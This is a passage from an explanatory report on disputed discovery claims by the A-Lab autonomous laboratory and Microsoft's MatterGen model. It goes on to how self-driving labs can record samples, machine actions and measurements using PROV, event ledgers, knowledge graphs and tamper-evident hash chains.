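which is within 0.0004 of the value in the file. In the other direction, the value in the file implies that 25.8 per cent of the metal atoms are nickel, compared with 25 per cent in the recipe. The powder therefore matches an ordinary member of the series between magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. An ordered crystal with the same composition could have almost the same cell size, so the missing peak is the stronger evidence against the prediction.

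### When the pattern cannot settle it

For other targets, the X-ray data were less decisive.

| Target | Evidence that would show the predicted order | What the A-Lab's data contained |
|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | A peak at 21.1° | No such peak |
| Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ | A very strong peak at 17.9° | No strong peak there |
| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | A few very weak extra peaks | Nothing that could settle the question |
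| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | A peak at 9.3° | No data, because the scan started at 10° |

The A-Lab's list of successes includes Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ and four similar lead compounds. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so X-rays barely distinguish a crystal in which they are ordered from one in which they are not. Leeman and colleagues could not prove that the A-Lab's versions were disordered, but they argued that when a known material and an unknown one explain the data equally well, the known one is the better conclusion.

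Judging a structure by *R* alone has a weakness. *R* measures the total mismatch between the predicted and measured diffraction patterns, and one small missing peak adds little to it, so a program trained to reduce *R* is unlikely to reject a structure because of that peak. Yet the claim that a material is new may depend entirely on it, whereas a peak of the same size from a trace of impurity might hardly matter. Leeman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state how a material differs from known ones and then look for evidence of that difference. They also recommend measuring its chemical composition, because different combinations of elements can give nearly identical patterns. The pattern predicted for CaNi(PO₃)₄, for instance, is almost the same as that of a known nickel phosphate that contains no calcium.

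### The first reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab project, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he provided more data, which in his view confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The team also argued that the materials were new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues answered that, if so, the phrase "novel materials" in the A-Lab paper's title and abstract was highly misleading.

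The second half of Ceder's reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment, since an autonomous laboratory may produce useful results even if its analysis is rougher than an expert's. But that defence doesn't support the claim of discovery, because whether a compound is already in the literature doesn't depend on who analysed the sample.

In the *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and judged that the A-Lab had correctly identified 36 of 40 compounds. The other four were inconclusive because diffraction alone could not distinguish them from known compounds. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed this analysis. The team also removed one of the original 41 compounds, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had mistakenly been in the training data and so was not new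 to the platform.

The paper's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The statement that 52 targets had no earlier reports has been replaced by an acknowledgement that chemists had previously reported the same or closely related compositions for many of them. A table in the supplement lists these reports for each target. For Mg₃NiO₄, it lists a 1992 study of a disordered oxide with exactly that composition.

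The table gives an earlier report of the same or a related material for 44 of the 57 remaining targets and none for the other 13. The team lists 38 of the 44 as made, including those made by hand and those now inconclusive, but only four of the 13, a comparison that neither side drew. The numbers are small, and some of the "related" materials are only loosely related, but the difference suggests that the A-Lab's overall success rate is a poor guide to how often it could make a truly unreported material.

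Those four are also among the compounds for which Leeman and colleagues found the evidence weakest. They considered the original fits for KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄ too poor to support any conclusion, and the fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, may contain no calcium. The later fits by hand may have strengthened the case for some of the four, but measuring their composition would be more convincing.

### Reconciling the totals

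Readers of the dispute meet a confusing number of totals, partly because the two sides counted different things.

| Total | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 58 (71%) | A-Lab team, 2023 | Compounds the A-Lab made without human changes to the synthesis |
| 43 of 58 (74%) | A-Lab team, 2023 | The 41, plus two that people made by reheating at a higher temperature or regrinding |
| 43 of 55 (78%) | A-Lab team, 2023 | The same 43, leaving out three targets with doubtful calculations |
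| 36 and 7 | Leeman and colleagues | The same 43, divided into products that were more than half target and those that were less |
| 3 of 58 (5%) | Leeman and colleagues | Compounds they could accept as correctly made, all of them already known |
| 40 of 57 | A-Lab team, 2026 | The original 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| 36 of 57 (63%) | A-Lab team, 2026 | The 40 without the four inconclusive compounds |
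| 38 of 57 (67%) | A-Lab team, 2026 | The 36, plus the two that people made |

"Errors in 35 of 36" and "36 of 40 confirmed" refer to different sets of compounds, and both sets contain 36 by coincidence. The critics' 36 includes Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds that people made, none of which is in the team's 36. It also leaves out the seven compounds that made up less than half of their powders.

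Whether the A-Lab identified its products correctly is a separate question from whether those products were new. In the manual reanalysis, Szymanski and colleagues checked whether known compounds other than the target could explain each diffraction pattern, and they report that all 36 patterns needed the target for a satisfactory fit. But they count a partly disordered version of the target as a match, so a powder of a well-known disordered material can pass this test. The A-Lab could therefore have identified all 36 compounds correctly by the team's criterion without discovering a new material.

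### What the two sides still judge differently

The clearest remaining disagreement is over whether a disordered product counts as a success. Szymanski and colleagues argue that it does, because the databases can only represent a material as ordered, even if it forms with some disorder in the laboratory, and they still count Mg₃NiO₄ as made. Leeman and colleagues reject this because an ordered and a disordered crystal can behave very differently. Both sides seem to agree on what was in the crucible, since the A-Lab team's own structure file for Mg₃NiO₄ is disordered.

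Each position makes sense for a different purpose. The disordered product is a fair success as a test of whether software can find a recipe that combines certain elements in a certain framework, but it is a failure as the discovery of a material if the prediction was new only in how it ordered the atoms.

The sides also differ on how much X-ray diffraction can prove. The A-Lab team considers it reliable for identifying the main compound in a powder, but agrees that the software has difficulty with mixtures and would benefit from electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Leeman and colleagues consider the automated analysis unreliable, and they think a product containing just over half target compound falls far below the usual standard for reporting a new material. Their 2024 count of three correct syntheses predates the reanalysis by hand, so it may now be too low. But most of the 36 confirmations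 rest on the same X-ray patterns, so they do not resolve the objection that some patterns fit more than one compound.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not part of either group, told Chemistry World that the approach was very interesting and deserved a prominent publication. But she thought a knowledgeable person would have to determine what the laboratory had made until the software could handle elements that share positions.

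### What the record allowed

The critics could check the A-Lab's results only because the team had published much of its evidence. For each reported success, the supplement contained a plot of the measured pattern and a file describing the structure used to fit it. The structure files were especially useful. By comparing them with the original predictions, Leeman and colleagues found the eight compounds among the 36 whose structures had changed. For four of these, a standard program that works out a crystal's symmetry was enough to reveal the change. In the other four, the symmetry was the same, but elements that should have had separate positions now shared them.

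Szymanski and colleagues had described this practice in general terms in their methods. When the automatic fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target. Readers needed a short decision-record entry beside each affected compound, giving the original structure, the replacement, the reason for the change, and whether a person or a program had made it. These entries would have shown in 2023 that several of the "predicted" compounds no longer had the predicted structure, and that a person had helped to identify some of the autonomous laboratory's products.

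Leeman and colleagues had to recover the measurements by tracing the published plots with software. The software had trouble recognising the green dots that marked the measured intensities, so they reconstructed those intensities by adding the published difference curve to the calculated one. They also lacked the original measurement settings and had to estimate the peak shapes. They warned that the resulting data were of lower quality than the original and that their fits were not definitive. With the original data and settings, both sides could have tested their structures on the same data from the start, and the critics' results would have been harder to dismiss.

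The published record also didn't show which known materials the A-Lab's analysis had considered and rejected. A good fit to the ordered target is weak evidence if nobody tried fitting the disordered version. For MgTi₂NiO₆, a table comparing the fits of the two versions would probably have shown that the data could not distinguish between them.

A record of the novelty search would have shortened the dispute more than any other missing record. The table that now accompanies the paper lists earlier publications, reported compositions and notes on disorder for each target. Many of these publications date from the 1980s and 1990s. If this table had been compiled before publication, the team could hardly have claimed that 52 targets had no previous reports, and the discussion could have focused on how well the laboratory works. Checking the targets against a similar list of the training data would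 have shown that Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ was in both.

Better records could not have settled everything. MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ might have had a peak at 9.3°, but the instrument never measured that angle. A more detailed log would also not include the composition of a powder if nobody had measured it. In these cases, someone would need to test the physical sample again. The A-Lab makes several grams of each product, which is plenty for further tests if the laboratory keeps and labels what is left.

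The correction to the A-Lab paper appeared just under 26 months after the paper was published. Until then, a reader who found only the original article would have seen a claim of 41 new materials. Leeman and colleagues had published their critique in March 2024, about 22 months before the correction.

### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

A similar mistake later happened with MatterGen, a generative AI model from Microsoft that proposes crystal structures with requested properties. MatterGen does not run experiments, so it is not an autonomous laboratory. In January 2025, Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft reported that they had used it to predict a new compound, TaCr₂O₆, and had then made a disordered version of it.

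In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that this material was already known. Chemists first reported a disordered tantalum chromium oxide with equal amounts of the two metals in 1971, and others determined its structure in 1972. The new material has the same arrangement of atoms, and its unit cell is about 0.03 per cent larger in one direction and 0.6 per cent larger in another. The known compound was in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions of it were in MatterGen's training data.

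The two published structures look different because they list the oxygen atoms at different coordinates. Rotating one cell by 90 degrees makes the coordinates agree to within measurement error. Software that compares structures has to match equivalent descriptions like these, and also match ordered and disordered versions of the same material. Juelsholt suspects that MatterGen's novelty check could not fully do either.

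The case is a little less clear than Juelsholt's word "identical" suggests. The predicted material has one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, and nobody had reported that exact ratio. But the ratio lies within a known solid solution that extends from pure chromium oxide to about 65 per cent tantalum. A laboratory could produce any number of "new" compositions by changing the ratio slightly. Juelsholt would accept one as an important discovery if it had better properties, but this one does not. Zeni and colleagues measured its resistance to compression as 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound.

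Juelsholt found no other previously reported compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, except for some iron-based oxides that Zeni and colleagues had themselves flagged as probable versions of disordered materials. The one bad example shows that a novelty check can fail even when the known compound is in the database, but it doesn't show how often the model repeats known compounds.

This audit started from much better records. Zeni and colleagues had put the measured pattern and the refinement file online, so Juelsholt could refine the original data without tracing a plot. The new fit suggested that 43 per cent of the metal atoms were tantalum, compared with 33 per cent in the original analysis. It also gave a chromium oxide impurity of 10 per cent by weight instead of 2 per cent.

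The refinement file contained the likely reason for the difference. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, and a refinement includes a value for how far they move. In the original analysis this value was zero, which is physically impossible. An error in this value distorts the estimated proportions of the elements. Juelsholt tested its effect by fixing it at various levels. Even at a tenth of an ångström squared, far below the value from the best fit, the tantalum content came out at 41 per cent. Juelsholt could therefore identify a specific setting that had probably produced the wrong answer, whereas the A-Lab's critics could usually show only that another explanation fitted the pattern better.

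Zeni and colleagues did not describe the X-ray instrument in enough detail, and Juelsholt could get realistic values for the atoms' movement only by assuming a particular correction for the width of the beam. If that assumption is wrong, the figure of 43 per cent may be wrong too. Juelsholt suggests measuring the sample again on a well-described instrument.

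## How are samples, machine actions and measurements recorded?

The A-Lab's critics had a plot and a structure file for every compound they examined, but they had to work out how some of the structures had changed between prediction and refinement. A laboratory can keep many files but few records of how one file or sample led to another. Software can follow those links if the laboratory stores them in a standard form, the most general of which is W3C's PROV.

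### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sorts everything in a history into entities, activities and agents. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a bottle of oxidant, a data file or a recipe. An activity, such as dispensing or measuring, happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity. It may be a person, an organisation or running software, so an agent in PROV need not be an AI agent.

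The model connects them with seven basic relations, all named in the past tense because they describe what happened and not what someone planned.

| Relation | Meaning | In the dye experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity began to use an entity | The dispensing used the oxidant solution |
| Was generated by | An activity finished producing a new entity | The mixture in the well was generated by the dispensing |
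| Was informed by | One activity used something that another had generated | The measurement was informed by the dispensing |
| Was derived from | One entity came from another by a change, an update or construction | The yield was derived from the curve |
| Was associated with | An agent had a role in an activity | The dispensing was associated with the robot |
| Was attributed to | An entity is ascribed to an agent | The report was attributed to the chemist |
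| Acted on behalf of | One agent had authority from another, which keeps some responsibility | The robot acted on behalf of the chemist |

A provenance record can represent one physical object as several entities. W3C gives the example of driving a car from Boston to Cambridge, which uses the entity "car in Boston" and generates the entity "car in Cambridge". In a laboratory, a plate before and after heating can be two entities, so that nobody attaches a measurement of the heated plate to the unheated one.

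PROV can also record the steps an agent intended to take as an entity called a plan, which can be linked to the agent's role in an activity. If a recipe calls for 100 microlitres of oxidant but only 70 reach the well, the recipe is the plan, and the 70 microlitres are recorded in the description of the activity and its product.

### Which results depend on a bad reagent?

Suppose the dye laboratory makes its oxidant solution from a powder. Run 11 uses two parts of oxidant, from lot 7 of the powder, and yields 40 per cent. A technician then opens lot 8. The optimiser takes the result of run 11 into account and proposes three parts for run 12, which yields 55 per cent. A chemist publishes two claims, and the record contains these activities:

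| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolving | Lot 7 | Stock A | Technician |
| Dissolving | Lot 8 | Stock B | Technician |
| Dispensing | Recipe 11, stock A, starting material | Sample 11 | Robot |
| Measuring | Sample 11 | Yield 11 (40%) | Instrument |
| Planning | Yield 11 | Recipe 12 | Optimiser |
| Dispensing | Recipe 12, stock B, starting material | Sample 12 | Robot |
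| Measuring | Sample 12 | Yield 12 (55%) | Instrument |
| Writing | Yields 11 and 12 | Claim 1: "Three parts of oxidant give more dye than two" | Chemist |
| Writing | Yield 12 | Claim 2: "Three parts of oxidant yield 55 per cent" | Chemist |

Months later, the supplier announces that lot 7 was contaminated. To find the published claims that depend on it, a program starts with a set containing only lot 7. It finds every activity that used something in the set, adds whatever those activities generated, and repeats until the set stops growing. The program adds stock A, then sample 11, then yield 11. Yield 11 leads to claim 1 and recipe 12, and recipe 12 leads to sample 12, yield 12 and claim 2.

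Both claims are now in the set, but only claim 1 is in doubt, because it compares a contaminated run with a clean one. Lot 7, the bad lot, affected claim 2 only by influencing which recipe the optimiser selected. Run 12 contained no powder from that lot, so the 55 per cent is still a sound measurement.

According to W3C, one thing can derive from another only if a chain of use and generation connects them, but such a chain doesn't prove derivation. A painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, and most people would not say that the painting derives from it. The laboratory therefore needs to record derivations as well. If the record shows that sample 12 was derived from stock B and the starting material, a program that follows only derivations will find claim 1 but not claim 2.

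The difference between the narrow and broad searches matters more in a closed loop than in an ordinary laboratory. If lot 7 went into the first 11 of 100 runs, the narrow search finds those 11, while the broad search finds all 100 because the optimiser used the early results to plan the later runs. The narrow search would miss a claim such as "no recipe works better than three parts". The contaminated results may have led the optimiser away from a better recipe, so this claim depends on lot 7 even if all the wells cited to support it were clean. An investigator should use the narrow search for measurements and the broad search for claims about the best of everything tried.

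The answer also depends on how finely the laboratory divides its activities. If one entry covers filling a 96-well plate, and eight of the wells are controls without oxidant, the search finds all 96 wells. If each transfer has its own entry, the search finds only the 88 that received oxidant. The lot may also need dividing. If the powder was pure until somebody put a wet spatula in the bottle in March, the bottle's contents before and after are different entities, and the February runs are unaffected.

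A search can find only recorded links. Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, give the example of residue that one workflow leaves on a pipette. If lot 7 contaminated sample 12 through such residue, the table above would not link them.

None of this requires unusual software. The documentation of prov, a library that implements the model, includes a very similar example, finding the source files from which a report was derived. Getting the laboratory to create the entries is harder.

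### A sample's history as a list of events

PROV is general enough to describe a car, a painting or a newspaper article, so a laboratory must still decide what to record about a sample. One approach is event sourcing, a software engineering method that *Simulation of Derivatives Post-Trade Services using an Authoritative Data Store* (2021) explains for financial trades. The system stores every change as an event in a list that only grows, and can recompute its present state by replaying the events, much as a bank calculates a balance from deposits and withdrawals.

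Statt, Rohr and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to materials in *ESAMP*. Their database has three main types of entry: samples, the processes they undergo, and the data those processes produce. A measurement counts as a process because it may alter the sample. The database requires only that each sample has a unique identifier and that the processes can be put in order. People who work by hand rarely note the time to the second, so they can enter the date and a running count of the day's experiments.

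Statt and colleagues assume at first that every process changes a sample irreversibly, and the user then relaxes this assumption with explicit rules. This avoids a mistake that is easy to make when a sample keeps the same label throughout. For example, a researcher might measure the composition of a thin film, run an electrochemical test that unexpectedly changes the composition, and then record a spectrum. The label would connect the spectrum to the original composition measurement, even though the two describe different materials.

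Suppose the film undergoes, in order, a composition measurement, a photograph, the electrochemical test, another photograph and the spectrum. Under the strict assumption, no two of these measurements describe the same state. If the user specifies that only the electrochemical test changes the film, there are two states, and the user may combine the composition with the first photograph but not with the spectrum. If someone later discovers that the camera's lamp bleaches the film, they can change the rule and repeat the search, because the events are still recorded.

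Statt and colleagues tested the approach on a database of more than 6 million measurements of 1.5 million samples. They wanted to predict how well a metal oxide would catalyse the release of oxygen from water. The measure was overpotential, the extra voltage that the reaction needs, so lower is better. They trained models on three selections from the same data:

| Selection | Measurements | Different histories |
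|---|---|---|
| All relevant measurements | 660,260 | 19,129 |
| Catalysts heated to 400°C, latest measurement only | 66,653 | 304 |
| The same, at a pH close to 13 and after at least 100 minutes of use | 20,012 | 29 |

A history here is the ordered list of process types before the measurement. The predictions improved with each step down the table, even though the models had far less data. In one test with cerium, iron, manganese and nickel, a model trained on the middle selection had an average error of 143 millivolts when given only the composition. Adding details of the sample's treatment and measurement reduced the error to 25 millivolts, about the uncertainty of the measurement. That was one of 63 sets of elements, and on the full, mixed data, adding those details slightly increased the average error. Still, the results are good evidence that a sample's history contains information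 that its composition does not.

Most materials databases omit a sample's treatment history, according to *Complex materials engineering via Provenance Action Graphs* (2026). They identify a material by its composition or structure and attach measured or calculated properties to it. This works poorly when two samples have the same composition but were treated differently.

A database entry also has to stay connected to the physical sample it describes. In *Towards Defect Phase Diagrams* (2025), researchers put a QR code on each specimen and scan it with a phone to open its record. When someone cuts a large specimen into pieces, each piece becomes a "child" of the original. Statt and colleagues use the same kind of link so that a child inherits its parent's history. If lot 7 is the parent of stock A, researchers can find every sample made from stock A among lot 7's descendants. In *Evolve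 with Your Research* (2025), the sender records a sample's shipment and the recipient confirms its arrival, so a missing confirmation shows that the sample's location is uncertain.

No laboratory can record everything that happens to a sample, as Statt and colleagues acknowledge. Laboratories usually assume that a sample does not change in storage, but an air-sensitive material may degrade on the shelf. They hope that machine learning will eventually reveal such hidden processes by comparing many sample histories. That might work for a fault that recurs across thousands of samples, but probably not for a single error, such as someone leaving a bottle open.

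### Commands, specifications and packages

Other tools cover what happens before and after the sample's own history. SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation), the closest of these to the machines, gives software a common way to describe and control instruments. Each instrument offers features, which contain commands it can carry out and properties other software can read. A shaker might have a command to shake at a given speed for a given duration, and a property for its current speed. UniteLabs, which sells software based on the standard, emphasises that every value has a defined type. A command defined this way leaves much less room for interpretation than the instruction "with shaking overnight" in King's yeast protocol.

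SiLA 2 covers communication between software and instruments. According to the documentation for SiLA 2 Manager, a program that connects SiLA 2 devices, the standard does not cover building those devices into a workflow. A log of SiLA 2 commands can therefore show that a shaker received an instruction to run at 400 revolutions a minute, but other software has to connect that instruction to a sample and a reason. *5.1 Automation*, a specification for laboratory devices from another standards body, the OPC Foundation, goes further by having devices return results with user information, times, action identifiers and sample identifiers.

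A standard message can only include what the instrument measured. Canty, Koscher and colleagues, who built a laboratory for discovering dye-like molecules, found that commercial equipment does not log enough detail and often needs extra cameras or sensors. Their software can also change a workflow while it is running, for instance by adding a purification step after a successful reaction. The completed experiment may therefore differ considerably from the one the designer proposed, in which case the original plan alone is not an accurate record of what was done.

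*Experiment Specification, Capture and Laboratory Automation Technology (ESCALATE)*, by Pendleton, Cattabriga and colleagues, describes a system that works at the level of whole experiments. ESCALATE stores a specification that both people and machines can read, then collects data about the experiment in a matching form. It also tracks chemicals and reagents by unique identifiers, and a search for lot 7 would start from these. An early installation carried out 55 rounds of algorithmically controlled experiments on crystals of metal halide perovskites, a family of materials used in solar cells.

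RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) is a format for handing finished work over to readers or auditors. It packages research files with a structured description of them. For the dye, one package could contain the raw curves, the analysis code, the table of yields and a description of how they relate, so a reader doesn't have to guess which file the graph came from. Packaging doesn't make the records more complete, so a curve that nobody saved will be missing from the package too.

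### Linking Cambridge and Singapore

These tools become harder to combine when an experiment is spread over two institutions. In *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories*, Bai, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) connected robots in Cambridge and Singapore through a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "this experiment used that bottle", and each type of thing and link has an agreed definition. Programs also used the graph to coordinate the work. They checked it for new tasks and wrote their results back to it, so each laboratory's results were available when the other planned its next run.

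The robots searched for cheap, high-yielding conditions for a well-known reaction between benzaldehyde and acetone. They completed 65 runs in three days and reached a yield of 93 per cent. Before starting, the team checked that both laboratories gave consistent results under two control conditions.

Two faults during the campaign put false yields in the shared record, and the software caught only one. In Singapore, the instrument that separates and measures the products failed after about ten hours. A reference peak moved, and the software identified the wrong peak and calculated a yield above 3,500 per cent. The programs treated this as abnormal, left it out of later planning and emailed a developer, who took the equipment out of the campaign. In Cambridge, a small shift made the software miss the product's peak and record a yield of 0 per cent, which was then used to plan later experiments.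 A simple check can catch a yield above 100 per cent because it is impossible, but it cannot tell a false zero from a real one. Bai and colleagues report that the corrected yield would not have changed the final set of best conditions, and they describe automated quality control as an unresolved problem.

The graph could at least help an investigator trace the false zero. It stores the inputs and outputs of each step, so the investigator can search it for experiments in one laboratory that informed a design in the other. It doesn't show exactly when operations such as robot arm movements happened, because the equipment's software did not provide that information. An investigator might be unable to tell from the graph, for example, whether two liquids came into contact before or after a heater reached its target temperature.

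Mosbach, Taylor and colleagues publicly released the complete set of links from the campaign, and notes on individual data points, in *Research Data supporting "A Dynamic Knowledge Graph Approach to Distributed Self-Driving Laboratories"*. They anonymised the hardware descriptions, so an outsider who learned of a defect in a particular instrument would probably need the laboratories' help to find the runs that used it.

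The record of impurities is also incomplete. The team used chemicals as supplied, with purities above 99 per cent for the liquids and 97 per cent for the sodium hydroxide. The graph can mark a chemical as containing an unidentified component, but it cannot yet record that component's concentration. If a supplier later reported a specific contaminant, the graph could help researchers find the affected runs but not estimate how badly each was affected.

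### The OpenSDL event ledger

Bai and colleagues' graph records which result led to which experiment. OpenSDL, which Zhang and colleagues described in October 2026, is designed to record the much shorter steps between a proposed action and the machine's response. Its event ledger is a list in which each entry covers one such step. The following entry, with invented values, is for the moment when the software tells the robot to add oxidant to the dye well:

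| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Run 12 | Groups all events from one attempt at a task |
| Event identifier | 503 | Lets other events refer to this one |
| Type | Dispatch | Gives the stage that the action has reached |
| Runtime clock | 8,052 seconds | Times the event on the control software's own clock |
| Device time | 02:13:32 | Gives the time reported by the robot |
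| Role and operation | Liquid handler, execute | Describes the capability in general terms |
| Arguments | 100 microlitres of oxidant, well C4 | Summarises the checked instruction |
| Status | Accepted | Gives the outcome so far |
| Causal parents | 502 | Identifies the event or events that led to this one |

The ledger needs two times for each event because laboratory clocks show different times. Suppose the robot's clock is 40 seconds slow and the shaker's is 60 seconds slow. The robot adds oxidant at 02:14:12 and the shaker starts at 02:14:20, but their clocks read 02:13:32 and 02:13:20. An investigator who sorted the events by device time would wrongly conclude that the shaker started before the robot added the oxidant.

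The runtime clock helps order events because it only moves forward, even if someone resets the computer's date. It isn't enough on its own, so the design also stores each device's clock offset and each event's causal parents. If the completed dispensing is recorded as the parent of the shaking, the dispensing came first, whatever the clocks show. An event can have several parents, as when the shaker has to wait for both the oxidant and the starting material.

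A normal action passes through five types of event. The first, the proposal, is the action that the planning software requests. The gate event records whether a set of checks, including a proposed safety gate, allowed the action and why. The dispatch sends the instruction, the acknowledgement records the device's response, and the completion records that a stated condition has been met. A sixth type, compensation, covers steps to recover from a fault. The design requires the software to store the proposal and the gate's decision before it dispatches the instruction, so an action should not happen if the software fails to log it.

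Returned messages have three possible states. "Accepted" means that the command is in the device's queue, "completed" means that its completion condition is met, and "failed" means that the device or its connection cannot finish the job. Each instruction also carries a key that lets the system recognise duplicates. If the robot adds the oxidant but its reply is lost, the control software may send the instruction again. The system uses the key to avoid adding a second dose, which would leave the well with 200 microlitres.

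Together these entries distinguish three faults that look the same in the well, where the instrument finds little or no dye:

| Recorded step | Bad proposal | Blocked action | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 10 microlitres by mistake | 100 microlitres | 100 microlitres |
| Gate | Approved | Refused because a temperature reading was out of date | Approved |
| Dispatch | 10 microlitres | None | 100 microlitres |
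| Return | Accepted, then completed | None | Accepted, then failed |
| Where to look first | Planning software | Temperature sensor | Robot |

Zhang and colleagues propose a label for each failed attempt. In addition to these three faults, the labels cover instructions in an invalid format, unavailable devices or workspaces, and attempts that nobody can reconstruct from their records. If several things go wrong, the main label describes the first event that prevented normal completion, so that a timeout following a refusal is not attributed to the robot.

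The labels have limits. In the first column, every step finished normally, so the attempt might not be classed as a failure. The ledger shows that the 10-microlitre figure came from the planning software, but someone still has to realise that it was wrong. A blocked tip is harder to detect. If the robot cannot measure the liquid and reports "completed" once its plunger has moved, the entries are the same whether it delivers 70 microlitres or 100.

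So far, the team has built a control engine, software that communicates with devices, and a database of commands, device events and the raw data exchanged with the devices. The database stamps each item with its arrival time by an ordinary clock. The team has proposed but not yet built the causal parents, calibrated clocks, six event types, safety gate, failure labels and connections to PROV and SiLA 2. The present version could help an investigator find the command sent to the robot and the reply, but not yet follow the whole chain from a proposal to its result.

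A complete ledger would also let software replay the recorded events. Zhang and colleagues propose three forms of replay: repeating only the checks, sending the actions to a simulation, and repeating approved actions on real hardware. Comparing two records can be just as useful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes earlier work that compared the provenance of two computational runs and found where they diverged. Two dye runs with different yields might diverge at a new batch of powder or a changed peak boundary.

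### What a microscope's saved files contained

Most laboratories have no such ledger. Kalinin and colleagues' August 2026 study of an atomic force microscope is a good test of how much can be recovered from ordinary files, because the researchers deliberately used only what the microscope had saved. The archive of about 118,000 records included 32,677 images and 85,619 measurements at individual points.

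| Question | What the team recovered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| When was the microscope in use? | Valid times for all but two records, and 1,223 sessions if an hour's gap marks a new one | Time spent on adjusting, waiting and moving data |
| What was under the tip? | The material in about 20 per cent of records, from folder names | The material in about 80 per cent |
| Which tip was in use? | 359 points at which the tip or its calibration had probably changed | The identity of any tip |
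| Who or what was in control? | An estimate based on the rhythm of the measurements | Any stored controller identity |

The missing information about materials is the most serious gap for anyone who has to correct an error. If a supplier recalled one of the materials, four-fifths of the microscope's records would not show whether it was among the samples. The information may still exist, because users of shared microscopes often keep their own notes on their samples, but the files do not link to those notes.

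The team estimated who was in control from the intervals between measurements. Scripts tend to repeat at regular intervals, whereas people pause to look at an image or change a setting. The team treated a measurement as machine-paced if at least 60 per cent of the intervals around it fell into two narrow ranges. This is sensible, but it only separates regular from irregular work. It can't be used to distinguish a simple script from an AI agent, and an agent that takes a variable time to choose its next step could be misclassified as a person. Recording who or what was in control of each event would have been more reliable.

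The tip matters because it is part of the measuring system and wears out. The team inferred tip changes from jumps in stiffness and calibration values. A threshold of 25 per cent divided the archive into 360 periods, and a threshold of 15 per cent divided it into 489. Some jumps could be recalibrations of the same tip, and a new tip that closely matched the old one would leave no jump.

This gap could easily produce a spurious finding. The tip's operating frequencies fell into separate bands that depended on the state of the tip, and within the densely populated bands, room temperature explained no more than 6 per cent of the variation. But when the team plotted all the frequencies against temperature, the points could be mistaken for a broad relationship. The missing material names could mislead in a similar way. Work on each material came in blocks of weeks or months, so an apparent change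 in the microscope's behaviour over time could just reflect a change of sample.

Conditions in the room can sometimes explain an experiment's results. Kalinin and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers searched the records of 8,470 robotic crystallisation experiments and found that the results depended on humidity. They suspected that traces of water were responsible and tested this with 1,296 further experiments. Without humidity readings, the effect would have looked like random failure.

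The team recommends that future instruments record the sample and its current state, the tip, the controller, the action, its outcome and any error, along with temperature, humidity, vibration and the power supply. It also recommends logging failed and unsaved work. A facility would keep operators' names for its own use but replace them with codes in shared data. All of this has to be recorded at the time, because although the files could be used to reconstruct a surprising amount of the microscope's activity, later analysis could not recover sample names that nobody had entered.

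### Protecting the record from later changes

A detailed record is of little use in a dispute if the people under suspicion could have edited it. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. To correct the yield of run 11, the chemist adds a new entry that refers to the old one and explains the change. Both entries remain visible.

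Append-only behaviour is often just a rule in the software. OpenSDL's existing database works this way, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with sufficient privileges could still alter it. They recommend stricter access controls and tamper-evident storage, in which changes leave signs.

A hash chain is a common way to get those signs. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, and the same data always gives the same number. In a chain, the hash of each entry is calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so it depends on everything that came before. For illustration, take a very simple function in which *x* is the number recorded in an entry and *h* is the hash:

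new *h* = remainder of (31 × previous *h* + *x*) ÷ 997

The chain starts from a hash of 0. For the second entry below, 31 × 70 + 412 = 2,582, and dividing by 997 leaves a remainder of 588.

| Entry | Number recorded | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 70 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume delivered, microlitres | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Area of the dye's peak | 412 | 588 | 521 |
| Yield, per cent | 40 | 322 | 239 |

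If someone changes only the volume, the first stored hash no longer matches. To hide this, they must recalculate that hash and every later one, which changes the last hash to 239. Another laboratory or a journal that received the original 322 on the day of the experiment will see that the two don't match.

The log needs an outside copy of its latest hash because a person who controls the whole log can rewrite it from the beginning and produce a consistent chain. They can also delete the last entry, since the remaining entries still match each other. Depositing the latest hash elsewhere every midnight protects the entries up to the last deposit but leaves the current day's entries exposed.

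The hash function in this example is also far too weak for real use. A forger could change the volume to 100 and the peak area to 479, which restores the second hash to 588 and leaves the final value at 322. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, such as SHA-256, which are designed to make such compensating changes infeasible to find.

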